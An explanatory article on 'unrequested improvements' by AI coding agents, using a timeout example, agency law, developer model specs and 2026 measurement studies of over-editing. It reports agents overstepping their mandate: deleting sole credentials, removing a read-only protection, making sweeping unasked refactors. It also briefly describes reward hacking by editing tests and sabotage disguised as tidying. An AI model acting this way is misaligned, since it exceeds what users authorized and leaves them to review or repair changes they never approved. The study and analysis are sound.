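# Unrequested improvements by helpful AI agents

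## What an unrequested improvement is

An unrequested improvement is a change to existing work that the user didn't ask for and the task doesn't need, but that an AI agent makes because it counts as better by some standard of quality. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools, editing files and running commands over many steps. The failure can occur in any kind of existing work. For example, an agent asked to correct the spelling in a letter may also smooth its sentences. Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, because researchers can count the lines an agent changed and run the program to see what the changes did.

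### A small example

Suppose a program has a function that fetches data over a network. The function takes a setting called `timeout`, the number of seconds to wait for a reply, which defaults to 10. A user asks a coding agent to raise the default to 30.

```python
# before
if timeout is None:
    timeout = 10

# the edit the user asked for
if timeout is None:
    timeout = 30

# what the agent wrote
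timeout = timeout or 30
```

`None` is Python's marker for "no value given". The agent's line contains the new default and is shorter, but `or` replaces any value that counts as false, including 0 as well as `None`. Some callers elsewhere in the program pass a timeout of 0, meaning "do not wait". They used to get control back at once, but after the change they wait up to 30 seconds.

The case is invented, but its details are ordinary. Zero means "do not wait" in Python's network sockets, as yselivanov (2017) noted on the language's bug tracker. Haase and Dower (2015), in *PEP 505*, a proposal for new operators to handle missing values, rejected `or` as a substitute because it checks for any false-like value and not specifically for `None`. Python's official style guide warns against a similar mistake, writing `if x` when the programmer means `if x is not None`. Python's creator, van Rossum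 (2002), described encountering that mistake in *Style guide (PEP 8) updated*, in a project where `x` was a database object that could count as false when empty. The database was never empty during testing, so the developers caught the fault only much later.

The model in a coding agent produces only text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, instructions and permission rules, and turns its output into edits and commands. A patch is the full set of changes that an agent or a developer submits for a task. In this example, the patch removes two lines and adds one. A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and check the results. Suppose the suite for this function checks that the default is now 30 and that a caller who passes 5 gets 5. Both tests pass, but the suite does not detect the problem because no test tries 0.

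Refactoring means restructuring code to improve its quality without changing what it does. A hurried reader of the patch would probably take the agent's shorter line for a refactoring of the old test for `None`.

### Three conditions

A change is an unrequested improvement when

- it lies outside the mandate, meaning everything the request permits, whether the user stated it or fairly implied it;
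- the task does not need it; and
- the agent makes it because it counts as better by some standard of quality, such as brevity or robustness.

The shortened line meets all three conditions. The user asked for a different number, changing only the number would have been enough, and many programmers prefer one line to two. The easiest way to check whether the definition needs all three is to remove them one at a time.

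Without the mandate condition, the definition would also cover work that the user asked for. If the user had written "raise the default to 30 and tidy the function while you are in there", the same line would affect callers who pass 0 just as badly, but it would be an ordinary bug in requested work. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) deals with a less obvious case, in which agents keep refactoring because the user keeps repeating the request, even though the code no longer needs changing. The agent makes these edits in the name of quality, but the user asked for every one. This is also a fault, but its remedy is nearly the opposite of the one for unrequested improvements, because the agent should be more willing to tell the user that nothing is left worth changing.

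The need condition separates unrequested improvements from cases where an agent does something the task requires but the user or the system has forbidden. The condition can look redundant because a user who asks for a result normally permits whatever it requires, as the next section discusses. If another line in the program rejects any timeout above 20, the agent has to change that line too, and no sensible user would object. But Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, built a scenario in which a feature requires an edit to one specific file, and the attempt to write to that file returns a read-only error. An agent that removes the protection has overreached, meaning it has acted outside its mandate. It should have reported the conflict between the task and its limits to the user. An unrequested improvement involves no such conflict,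 because the agent can complete the task without it.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) test whether a task needed each change in a finished patch. They split the patch into units, which are blocks of neighbouring changed lines, then undo one unit at a time and rerun the task's tests. They count a unit as needed only if the tests fail without it.

This procedure misses the shortening in the timeout example. The new default and the shortening are on the same line, so they form a single unit. Undoing that unit restores the old default of 10, a test fails, and the whole unit counts as needed. Catching the shortening requires a finer comparison, between the agent's edit and the smallest edit that would have done the job. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, can make that comparison because they plant small bugs in working functions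 and so know the smallest repair in advance. For the timeout request, the smallest edit replaces one number with another.

Relying on tests can also cause the opposite error, where requested work is marked as unneeded. If the user had asked for a check against negative timeouts and no test covered it, undoing the check would not make any test fail. Goel and colleagues treat the share of unneeded units as an upper bound on the true excess, because code that the tests do not need may still serve the developer's intent.

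Without the quality condition, the definition would include leftovers and mistakes. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched thousands of agent-written patches for refactorings and found two that rolled an entire Java project back to an earlier version, one touching 476 files and the other 111. It is hard to name a standard by which either improved the project. The detection software still counted 1,122 refactorings in the two, and the researchers dropped both from the study.

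This condition is also the hardest to check, because a patch shows what changed but not why. The kind of edit offers one clue. Zhu and colleagues show a function with an off-by-one index error, for which a one-line repair passes all five tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to validate the input, convert data types, mask missing values and resample a curve. No test required any of this, though a careful programmer might well include some of those safeguards when writing a function from scratch. Models' responses to instructions offer a second clue. When the researchers also asked for as much of the original code as possible to be kept, the excess edits shrank. The researchers suggest that the model then treats the existing code as evidence to preserve rather than something to improve on.

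An unrequested change counts as an improvement if it fits a recognisable standard of quality and that fit is the best available explanation for the change. The explanation is an inference from outputs and may not describe what happens inside the model, but the definition doesn't require certainty about that. The change doesn't have to make the work better, and the user doesn't have to share the standard.

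### Other failures that look similar

If the agent had typed 300 instead of 30, it would have made an ordinary mistake, a failure to do what the user asked. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes problems of capability from problems of authorization. An agent can complete the stated task and still do damage through actions the user never authorized. The timeout example contains both kinds of problem. A more careful agent could have written `timeout = 30 if timeout is None else timeout`, which is also one line and treats 0 correctly. That would fix the mistake, but the change would still be unrequested.

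Unrequested improvements also differ from gaming a test, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent that cannot get a function to work might edit the test that checks it, or write code that gives the right answer only for the inputs in the test. The user then gets less than they asked for, though the work appears to have succeeded, whereas an unrequested improvement typically gives them what they asked for plus something extra. A single patch can contain both reward hacking and unrequested improvements.

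Sometimes an attacker causes the extra action. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or file, and the agent reads and follows them. The timeout example involved no attacker. Qu and colleagues exclude such attacks by restricting their tests to benign tasks, in which the prompt is not hostile and the agent can finish without leaving the permitted scope.

The most serious mistake would be to confuse an overeager agent with one that pursues a hidden goal. Lim and Neo distinguish them by their goals: a scheming or sabotaging model acts for goals that diverge from the user's, while an overeager model tries to achieve what the user wants but goes further than a reasonable user would expect. The distinction is sound, but a single patch does not always show which kind of agent wrote it. A saboteur that wanted certain callers to hang could also have written `timeout or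 30` and passed it off as tidying. Telling the two apart takes more evidence, such as the steps that led to the edit or the agent's conduct across many tasks.

Sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of correctness or the user's own interests, is more closely related to unrequested improvement, and a later section discusses the connection. Over-editing also overlaps with unrequested improvement, but the term refers to the amount of change, so an agent can over-edit with permission. For example, a user might tell an agent to repair a function in any way it likes, and the agent might rewrite the whole function.

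### Why a good result does not make the change requested

If no caller ever passes 0, the shortened line is harmless, and some readers would find it nicer. The user still didn't ask for it. Whether an edit is within the request depends on what the user had asked for when the agent acted, not on how the edit turned out. If the agent never checked the callers, it was also lucky that the edit did no harm.

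Qu and colleagues define overeager actions formally. Let *A* be the set of actions that a prompt authorizes, explicitly or implicitly. An action is overeager if it lies outside *A* and either writes something or reads from a place marked as sensitive. The definition does not depend on whether the user ends up better off. In their leading example, a user asks for a casual tidy-up of a folder with five files, one of which holds the only copy of a set of production credentials. An agent that deletes the credentials along with the obvious rubbish has destroyed something valuable. If a second copy had existed elsewhere, deleting the credentials would have done little harm, but the agent would still have lacked permission to do it.

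A user of the code editor Cursor described an example in a bug report, *Composer having a run on neglecting rules* (2026). The user had asked what a certain input to a program was for, and the agent deleted the input. The user explained that this had been a question, and told the agent to add the episode to an incident report and do nothing else. The agent updated the report but also restored the deleted code. The restoration was a good change in that it undid the earlier error, but the user still listed it as unrequested. This is understandable, since the user had asked for a change only to the report and now had code in a state they had never confirmed.

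People value colleagues who do a little more than they were told, and a user who sees the shorter line may be glad to keep it. That affects how much a given unrequested improvement matters. But the user now has to decide whether to keep the line, and to decide properly they need to read the change and work out whether any caller passes 0. The edit they asked for would not have raised that question.

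### Cases from real projects

Tian and colleagues open with two pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. In both, agents made structural edits that were "neither explicitly requested nor implicitly required". In one, the task was to remove three lines of dead code, meaning code that no longer does anything, but the agent made 16,881 lines of structural changes across 89 files. Developers on the project compared the effect to a buffer overflow, a kind of security flaw.

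The other is close to the invented example. The agent was asked to increase a timeout to fix a flaky test, one that sometimes fails for no good reason. It also added a good deal of defensive code around the change. The reviewers replied that test code did not need it, asked the agent to "limit the changes to absolute minimum", and wanted the extra code removed before the patch could go ahead. Even if the extra code broke no callers, the reviewers had already spent time on code nobody wanted.

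Both are striking cases that the researchers chose as illustrations, so they don't show how common the failure is. In the same study's broader sample, agents mixed refactoring into their patches less often than human developers did.

Smaller incidents are probably more typical of what a single user meets. One user of Replit, a company whose agent builds applications, asked the agent to move a microphone icon and later described what happened in a forum post, *Lessons Learned*. The agent noticed similar voice-search code in two places and extracted it into one shared component, after which voice search stopped working altogether. The user and the agent spent two full tasks on debugging, then reverted everything and started again. The change that finally worked took about a dozen lines. According to the post, the duplication had been useful because it kept two parts of the application isolated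 from each other.

The agent wrote that account at the user's request, so its mention of an "instinct" to unify duplicated code is weak evidence about why the model acted as it did. The sequence of events is more reliable, since the user was there and chose to publish the account. The post also discusses whether the user was partly to blame for not asking for a minimal change. It concludes that the user was partly but not primarily to blame, because the smallest possible change should be the default for a request like "move this icon".

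## What a request permits an agent to do

Whether a change counts as an unrequested improvement depends on what the request permits, and people leave most of what they want unstated. A user who writes "raise the default timeout to 30" doesn't add that the program should still run afterwards, or that the agent should leave the other functions alone. The agent has to infer the unstated parts, and it can do so on several grounds.

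### Five readings of one request

The timeout example has a version in which another line rejects any timeout above 20. If a comment above the function also gives the default as 10 seconds, the agent can read the request in at least five ways, each permitting different changes.

| If the mandate rests on | the agent may |
|---|---|
| what the user said | replace 10 with 30 |
| what the task needs | also raise the limit of 20 |
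| what the user would plainly assume | also correct the comment, while keeping all other behaviour as it was |
| what the user would like if the agent asked | also shorten the line, for a user who prefers compact code |
| what is in the user's interest | look into why replies are slow, and perhaps leave the default at 10 |

The philosopher Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, drew similar distinctions to address the broader question of what an AI system as a whole should align with. The candidates are instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values, and Gabriel finds a difficulty with each. A user who wants one new number is asking for much less than a well-aligned system, so some of these arguments apply better than others to that kind of request.

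Following instructions to the letter soon goes wrong. Gabriel recalls King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally. An agent that changed 10 to 30 and stopped there would leave a program that rejects its own default. According to Gabriel, technical researchers largely agree that agents should not be this literal. They agree much less about how far an agent should go beyond the words of a request.

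The next candidate is what the user intends. In the timeout example, the intention covers both the limit of 20 and the outdated comment. The agent can find the limit by running the program and seeing it fail, but no test will fail because a comment is out of date. To know that the user expects a correct comment, the agent needs some knowledge of how programmers work. Gabriel says more generally that understanding the intention behind an instruction may require knowing the culture, institutions and practices that give words their implied meaning.

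Obvious assumptions also limit what the agent may do. The user assumes that callers who pass 0 will still get control back immediately, and would never think to write that down. The agent's shortened line violates that assumption.

Preferences are harder to use. One way to learn them is from behaviour, which Gabriel calls revealed preference. A coding agent could see from the project's history that the user has accepted compact one-line edits before. But many different goals fit the same behaviour. A user who accepted a shortened line may have liked it, not minded it, or not read it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise notes that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or valuing it.

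Gabriel's alternative is informed preference, meaning what the user would want if they were rational and knew the relevant facts. The two can differ over a single line of code. A user asked "shall I shorten this too?" might well say yes, but would say no if told that callers who pass 0 would then wait up to 30 seconds. An agent that hasn't checked the callers doesn't know the relevant facts either, so it can't claim to be acting on the user's informed preference.

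An appeal to the user's interest allows the agent to do the most. The agent might conclude that a longer timeout only hides a slow server, and it might be right. Gabriel holds that a person isn't entitled to do something just because it is in their interest. It is even less clear that their interest entitles someone else to change their work. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, studied requests where this matters, both in code and elsewhere. A business user gives a clear and lawful order, such as to draft payment terms that the parties have already negotiated, and the model quietly weakens or alters the terms. The altered contract might be more prudent, but it isn't what the parties agreed to.

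Gabriel argues that a well-aligned system must do more than follow people's intentions, because those may be irrational, misinformed or harmful. This gives an agent reason to warn the user, or in serious cases to refuse, but not to do extra work on a harmless request. Gabriel also argues that if agents work much faster than people, nobody can direct every step, so the agents will need to make sound decisions by default. This comes closer to justifying extra work. It supports filling gaps in a request, but not obviously enlarging the request, because an agent that can't reach the user can leave an optional change for later.

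The most defensible view is therefore that a request permits only the steps needed to carry it out and what the user would plainly assume. A competent listener would infer both from the user's words and the setting, so they are part of what the user communicated. The request didn't convey the user's tastes and interests. An agent may know some of these and can offer advice based on them, but they don't extend what it may change.

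A plain assumption is also a prediction about the user, so the difference between assuming something and liking it is partly a matter of degree. Still, users usually react differently when an agent leaves out something they assumed than when it leaves out something they would only have liked. They will think the job is unfinished if the comment still gives 10 seconds, but they won't think anything is missing if the line is still its old length. What users assume can vary between teams. If everyone on a project tidies each function they touch, an untidy function may count as unfinished work, and tidying is then part of the mandate.

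### Actual authority in law

Courts have long had to decide what a short instruction allows, because people often act for each other in business. In agency law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, the principal. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, set out the American rules in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). Courts often rely on the Restatement, though it does not bind them.

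Under section 2.01, a human agent has actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe that the principal wants them to act that way, based on what the principal has communicated to them in words or conduct. Under section 2.02, this authority covers acts that the principal named or implied, and acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as the agent reasonably understands those objectives when deciding how to act. If the agent knows what the principal means by a phrase, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the phrase means what a reasonable person in the agent's position would take it to mean in context.

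Lawyers call an agent's authority "express" when the principal has spelled it out and "implied" when it follows from the task and the circumstances. If a landlord tells a property manager to replace a broken boiler, the manager has express authority to buy a new one. The manager also has implied authority to hire a licensed fitter, which the job requires, and to have the old boiler taken away, which the job usually includes. The manager has no authority to repaint the hallway, even if it badly needs paint and the landlord would probably be pleased.

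Agency law draws a similar line between what a user would assume a request includes and what the user would merely like. Express authority corresponds to what the user said, and implied authority corresponds to what the task needs and what the user would plainly assume. A guess that the principal would enjoy a bonus doesn't create authority unless something the principal said or did supports it. The timing also matches, since authority is judged as of the moment the agent acts.

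A principal who learns of an unauthorized act may still approve it, which the law calls ratification. The act then has the same effect as if the principal had authorized it from the start. A user who reads the shortened line and decides to keep it is in roughly the same position. Under the Restatement, however, a principal who approves without knowing the material facts is generally not bound. By the same reasoning, a user who merges the patch without realising what happens to callers who pass 0 has not really agreed to the change.

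The comparison with AI agents is limited because the Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent. Only the method of interpreting an instruction applies to AI agents, and it must be adjusted. Section 2.01 depends on both what the agent believed and whether that belief was reasonable, but researchers can't reliably establish what a model believed when it made an edit. They can still assess reasonableness by asking whether a competent programmer, with the same request and the same files, would have thought that the user wanted the edit.

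What a request permits is less settled for a coding model than for a property manager. A property manager can rely on the customs of the trade and often on years of dealing with the same landlord, but a coding model works for many people whose habits conflict, and it may begin a task knowing little about the user. The law also gives human agents a reason to be careful when the limits of their authority are unclear, because an agent who exceeds them may have to compensate the principal. A model pays no compensation, so the restraint has to come from its training, its harness or the user.

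### A formal definition and the part it leaves open

Qu and colleagues put the idea of acting without authority into a form that a program can check. In slightly simplified notation, their condition is

```
overeager(op)  =  op ∉ A   and   ( W(op) ≠ ∅   or   R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅ )
```

*op* is a single action, such as a shell command or a file edit, and *A* is the authorized set, including what the prompt permits only implicitly. *W(op)* is everything the action changes in the environment, including files, running processes, network connections and the project's stored history. *R(op)* is what the action reads. *S* is a list of sensitive places that the researchers draw up beforehand, such as the record of past shell commands and the folder that holds a user's login keys. ∅ means "nothing", and ∩ means what two sets have in common.

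Under the bracketed part of the condition, harmless exploration doesn't count as overeager. An agent that reads every caller of the timeout function without being told to isn't overeager, and in this case the reading would have saved the user some trouble. An agent that searches the user's login keys for a faster way to deploy a program is overeager even if it changes nothing. A plan that the agent never carries out doesn't count either way.

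Most of this is mechanical once the researchers have a log of the agent's actions. The exception is defining *A*, and the result depends almost entirely on that definition. In the timeout request, the shortened line is authorized if *A* contains the action "edit this function", but overeager if *A* contains only "replace 10 with 30". The formula gives a definite answer in either case, but it can't be used to determine which description of the user's permission is right.

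Qu and colleagues write the authorized scope into each test scenario before any agent runs. They also write "traps", checks that detect particular forbidden actions, such as deleting the file with the only copy of the credentials. To check that a scenario can tell careful behaviour from careless, they run three scripted agents through it, one cautious, one moderate and one overeager. They keep the scenario only if the cautious script sets off fewer traps than the overeager one and an agent can finish the task without setting off any.

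These checks guard against badly built scenarios, but they don't show that an ordinary user would have understood the scope as the designers did. The difference hardly matters when an agent deletes credentials, because almost anyone would put that outside a casual tidy-up. But two sensible designers could disagree about whether shortening a line or adding a safety check is within scope.

Writing the scope into the prompt doesn't solve the problem, because it changes what the test measures. Qu and colleagues argue that an agent that can read the boundaries no longer has to infer them and can just match its actions to the text. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, removing the written scope raised the rate of overeager runs from zero to 17.1% on paired scenarios. Real users seldom list what is off limits, so agents most need to get the implicit part of *A* right.

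### What developers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, says that Claude should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, so giving only one would be too literal. A user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want changes to its content, so making them would be too liberal.

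The same passage lists several things Claude should attend to, which correspond fairly well to the five readings. Immediate desires are the outcomes the user wants from this exchange. Background desiderata are standards the user wouldn't think to mention, such as not switching to a different programming language. Final goals are the motives behind the request. A user who wants one bug fixed probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, "but not necessarily fix" them. Askell and colleagues also list the user's autonomy and wellbeing. If Claude disagrees with how a user wants to fix a bug, it can voice its concerns but should then try to fix it the user's way.

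In these examples, what Claude may do depends on how far an action goes beyond the words of the request. Claude does what the user has asked for or would take for granted. When it is reasoning from the user's deeper goals, it raises the issue but doesn't change the work. The text doesn't state this as a rule, and "not necessarily" leaves room for cases where Claude should fix the other bug too.

Askell and colleagues deliberately leave room for judgement. They generally prefer cultivating judgement to imposing strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate the situation at hand, though they accept that judgement is less predictable and harder to check. They also don't want an agent to be too timid. They say Claude should ask for clarification when a request is really ambiguous, but they count checking in more than necessary on simple agentic tasks as an annoying behaviour.

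OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models should use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. An agent's mandate can therefore be narrower than the user's own words suggest, for example if the developer has limited which files the agent may edit.

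*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary comparing the new version with the old, quotes OpenAI's warnings against a model that follows instructions only literally and, equally, against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". In OpenAI's example, a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also wants the model to check with the user when it sees a new opportunity that the user might want. An unrequested improvement is often such an opportunity, and an agent that makes it without asking skips this check.

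Side effects are changes that an action causes besides its intended result. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agentic work as a setting where the model fills in unstated details on its own while carefully controlling its side effects in the real world. An earlier version of the Spec (OpenAI, 2025) listed controlling side effects and staying within bounds among the ways to limit the damage from a model's errors. The principle on side effects was previously at the root level, where only OpenAI can change it. The 2026 revision moved it to the user level, which lets a user explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though it may change little in practice, since users could already permit particular side effects.

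Under both documents, an agent asked to change the timeout would probably change the number and whatever has to change with it, and mention anything else. The documents differ more in how they reach that answer. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. Under the Spec, users can work out which defaults they may switch off, because each default has a rank. Under the constitution, Claude weighs the user's wishes together with their goals and wellbeing in an overall judgement, which may handle odd cases better but makes it harder to predict what Claude will leave alone. Neither company offers a procedure for working out what a given request implies. Both documents describe intended behaviour, and Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's actual behaviour might not always match the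 constitution.

### Reporting a flaw and repairing it

Suppose that while changing the timeout, the agent notices that the function leaves its network connection open whenever a reply comes too late. The user would want to know about this bug. Both companies lean towards the view that the agent should mention it but normally leave it unfixed.

The case for reporting the bug instead of fixing it is that the user should decide what to do about it. They may already know about the bug, have a colleague working on it, or depend on the open connection for a reason that isn't visible in the code. Fixing it takes that decision away from them and adds a second change to a patch whose reviewer expected only one. Noticing the flaw gives the agent good evidence that something is wrong with the program, but very little evidence that the user wants this agent to change it now, in this patch.

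The law also distinguishes reporting a problem from fixing it. Under the Restatement, a human agent has a duty to pass on facts that the principal would wish to have (section 8.11) and a separate duty to act only within their actual authority (section 8.09). A property manager who finds a cracked roof tile during a boiler installation may have to tell the landlord without having the authority to order a new roof. For business documents, AlShikh similarly proposes that the model either write what the user requested or keep its suggested changes clearly separate from the main draft. Under the formal definition of an overeager action, a repair outside the authorized set is always overeager, but a message to the user can't be, because it changes no files.

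The argument for reporting flaws instead of fixing them is weakest when the flaws are small and obvious. If the agent sees a misspelt word in the comment it is already correcting, reporting it takes more of the user's time than fixing it would, because the user has to read the report, agree with it, send a second request and wait. Hardly anyone would refuse the correction, and a colleague who reported every typo without fixing any would soon be tiresome. Reporting larger flaws may also do less good than it seems, because when an agent works overnight, its warning may go unread while the bug continues to do damage.

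Someone who asks for an updated comment would plainly expect it to be free of spelling mistakes, so the request already covers fixing the typo and no exception is needed. An agent can also misjudge whether a flaw is small and its repair obvious. Replacing the test for `None` with `or` looked like a small and obvious improvement, but it broke the callers that pass 0. An exception for changes that seem obviously right would allow similar mistakes. An agent can recover much of the lost time by preparing the repair as a separate patch, which the user can accept with one click or ignore.

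The objection does have some force in emergencies. If an agent finds a script that is deleting customer records and nobody answers its messages, waiting for permission would be perverse. The legal test can allow for this, since a property manager who finds a burst pipe can reasonably believe that the absent landlord wants the water turned off, though not that the landlord wants new plumbing. Similarly, the agent could stop the script, but the decision about how to rewrite it can wait until the user is back.

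## How much of an agent's change the task needed

Need is the easiest to measure of the three conditions for an unrequested improvement. Researchers can remove a change from a finished patch and check whether the task still succeeds, but they can't look up what a user would have assumed. Several groups measured excess in this or a similar way in 2026. Their results seem to conflict, mostly because the groups compared the agent's work with different things.

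### Why patch size misleads

The simplest measure of excess is the length of a patch. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 Python tasks from open-source projects, where a patch succeeds if it passes the task's tests. Goel and colleagues found that the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines on this benchmark as the developer who originally did the task. Most of that surplus disappears when test code is left out of the comparison.

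| Lines counted | Agent lines per developer line (median model) |
|---|---|
| All files | 2.33 |
| All files except tests | 1.09 |
| Program code only | 0.86 |

The figure of 2.33 includes agents' tests but not developers' tests, because the benchmark keeps the developers' tests separate and uses them for grading. When Goel and colleagues sorted the agents' extra edits by type, 61% were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation and 5% were comments or formatting.

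A short patch can also contain more change than the task needed. The agent that wrote `timeout or 30` made the program shorter, so it would score well on a line count.

### Undoing one block at a time

Goel and colleagues therefore undo one block of changed lines at a time and rerun the task's tests, as described earlier. They merge two blocks separated by only one unchanged line, and they count a new file as a single block. They exclude blocks that contain only tests, documentation, configuration or comments. The patch's needed share is the number of needed code blocks divided by the total number of code blocks.

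The paper's example is a function called `parse_date`, which should return `None` for an empty string but raises an error. Suppose an agent submits a patch with four blocks.

| Block | What it does | Tests after undoing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks the type of the input | pass | unneeded |
| 2 | returns `None` for an empty string | fail | needed |
| 3 | renames a local variable | pass | unneeded |
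| 4 | writes a message to a debugging log | pass | unneeded |

The needed share is 1/4. The type check and the new name could be unrequested improvements, since many programmers would call them good practice. The log message is probably left over from the agent's search for the bug, so it would fail the quality condition.

Undoing blocks one at a time can give misleading results when blocks depend on each other. Suppose an agent adds an unwanted helper function and a line elsewhere that calls it. Undoing only the call breaks nothing, so the call counts as unneeded. Undoing only the function leaves the call with nothing to run, which crashes a test, so the function counts as needed. The opposite error occurs when two blocks each fix the same bug. No test fails when either one is undone alone, so both count as unneeded.

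### What the successful patches contained

Goel and colleagues applied the procedure to the developers' patches and to 7,660 successful runs by 18 models, all in GitHub's Copilot command-line harness. Of the runs, 6,728 were on SWE-bench Verified and 932 were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages.

| Benchmark | Needed share, agents | Needed share, developers |
|---|---|---|
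| SWE-bench Verified | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| DeepSWE | 0.797 | 0.785 |

By this measure, agents do not over-edit more than people do. On SWE-bench Verified, 11 of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, and only three left significantly more, all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. On DeepSWE, the average agent left about as much as the developers did.

A needed share of 0.887 means that about 11% of the code blocks in an average patch were unneeded. That average gives every patch equal weight, and a successful patch with only one code block scores a perfect 1 by definition. When all the blocks are pooled, about 26% of them were unneeded. For example, if one patch has a single needed block and another has nine blocks, three of them unneeded, the average patch has 17% unneeded blocks, but 30% of the pool is unneeded. The 11% figure describes a typical patch, but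 a reviewer working through many blocks would find a share closer to 26%.

Most of the unneeded code affects how the program behaves. Goel and colleagues had a language model write short scripts that called the changed code on various inputs, then ran them with and without each unneeded block. They found that 89% of the blocks changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error on inputs close to the ones in the tests. The other 11%, such as duplicate checks, made no difference that showed up when the scripts ran. The shortened timeout line also affected behavior. A reviewer therefore can't skip unneeded blocks as cosmetic.

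Agents wrote only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks while exploring or debugging, so leftovers from those steps explain very little of the unneeded code. They wrote 83% of the blocks while writing the fix itself. This fits the idea that agents add such code because they treat it as part of a good solution, although some of it may just be a clumsy way of solving the problem.

Weaker models don't consistently leave more unneeded code. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved almost the same share of SWE-bench Verified, about 81%, but Gemini left 1.23 unneeded code blocks per task and Sonnet left 0.34. Across all 18 models, success on that benchmark was unrelated to the share of a model's change that the task needed. On DeepSWE, the models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code.

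### A stricter check reverses the comparison

The procedure can mark useful code as unneeded when no test covers it. Goel and colleagues tried to correct for this by running their scripts on a third version of the program, which had the developer's patch. If that version behaved like the agent's full patch, they reclassified the agent's block as needed. They could check 3,559 of the unneeded blocks this way.

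| On the inputs tried, the developer's version behaved | Share of blocks |
|---|---|
| like the agent's full patch | 35.5% |
| like the agent's patch without the block | 44.6% |
| sometimes like one, sometimes like the other | 3.7% |
| like neither | 4.7% |
| the same either way, because the block had no visible effect | 11.5% |

This correction raised the agents' needed share on SWE-bench Verified from 0.887 to 0.925 and the developers' from 0.864 to 0.970. The agents' share went from 2.3 percentage points above the developers' to 4.5 points below it.

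The check itself partly causes the reversal, because it compares every block with the developer's own patch. Any visible effect of a developer's block automatically matches that patch, while agents had to match a solution they had never seen. The researchers checked 432 developer blocks that had been classed as unneeded, and all 363 that changed behaviour were reclassified as needed. When the researchers instead counted any block that changed behaviour as needed, for both groups, the agents were slightly ahead again, at 0.978 against 0.970.

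The ranking of agents and developers therefore depends on the measure used, and the evidence doesn't settle which ranking is right. The 44.6% figure is more informative. It represents 1,586 code blocks, roughly a tenth of those in the agents' patches, in which the agent changed program behaviour that the developer, working on the same issue, left alone. These blocks are the study's best candidates for unrequested improvements.

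### Unneeded for the tests and unwanted by the user

Even those blocks are only candidates, because a user may welcome code that no test requires. On SWE-bench Verified, the tests did not require 33% of the code blocks in the developers' own patches, though the developers presumably wrote them for a reason. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with larger patches, the tests required only about half of the developers' code.

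The location of unneeded code is one rough guide to whether people would want it. Goel and colleagues found that 43% of the blocks their method flagged were outside every function the developer had changed. The flag identified such blocks much better than block size did, which was no better than chance. But location is only a stand-in for a reviewer's opinion. The researchers designed a study in which people would label blocks as required or excessive, but left it for future work.

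Tests are the clearest case of extra work that may be welcome. Many projects expect a bug fix to come with a test, and in those projects a new test is part of the mandate even if the request never mentions one. Tests therefore are the extra work users are most likely to have assumed they would get, even though they do the most to make agents' patches look bloated. When the researchers planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the benchmark's own tests.

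### Repairs with a known smallest answer

Zhu and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by planting the bugs themselves, so they know the smallest repair. They put one or two errors, such as `<` in place of `<=`, in each of 400 short Python functions. Half of the smallest repairs change a single token (a unit of code such as a name or an operator), and none changes more than two lines.

They measure excess as a difference between two distances:

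```
excess = d(model's repair, buggy code) − d(smallest repair, buggy code)
```

Here *d* is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one version into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the smallest repair replaces one of them, so its distance is 0.01. If a model's repair replaces 31 tokens, its distance is 0.31 and its excess is 0.30. The researchers average the excess over repairs that pass the tests.

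Each model received one of two requests. The plain request ended with "Fix and complete my function", and the other added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". These results are for some of the models, at their highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess, with the added clause | Tests passed, plain request | Tests passed, with the added clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
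| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91% | 93% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 86% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.14 | 0.08 | 86% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 76% | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 71% | 79% |

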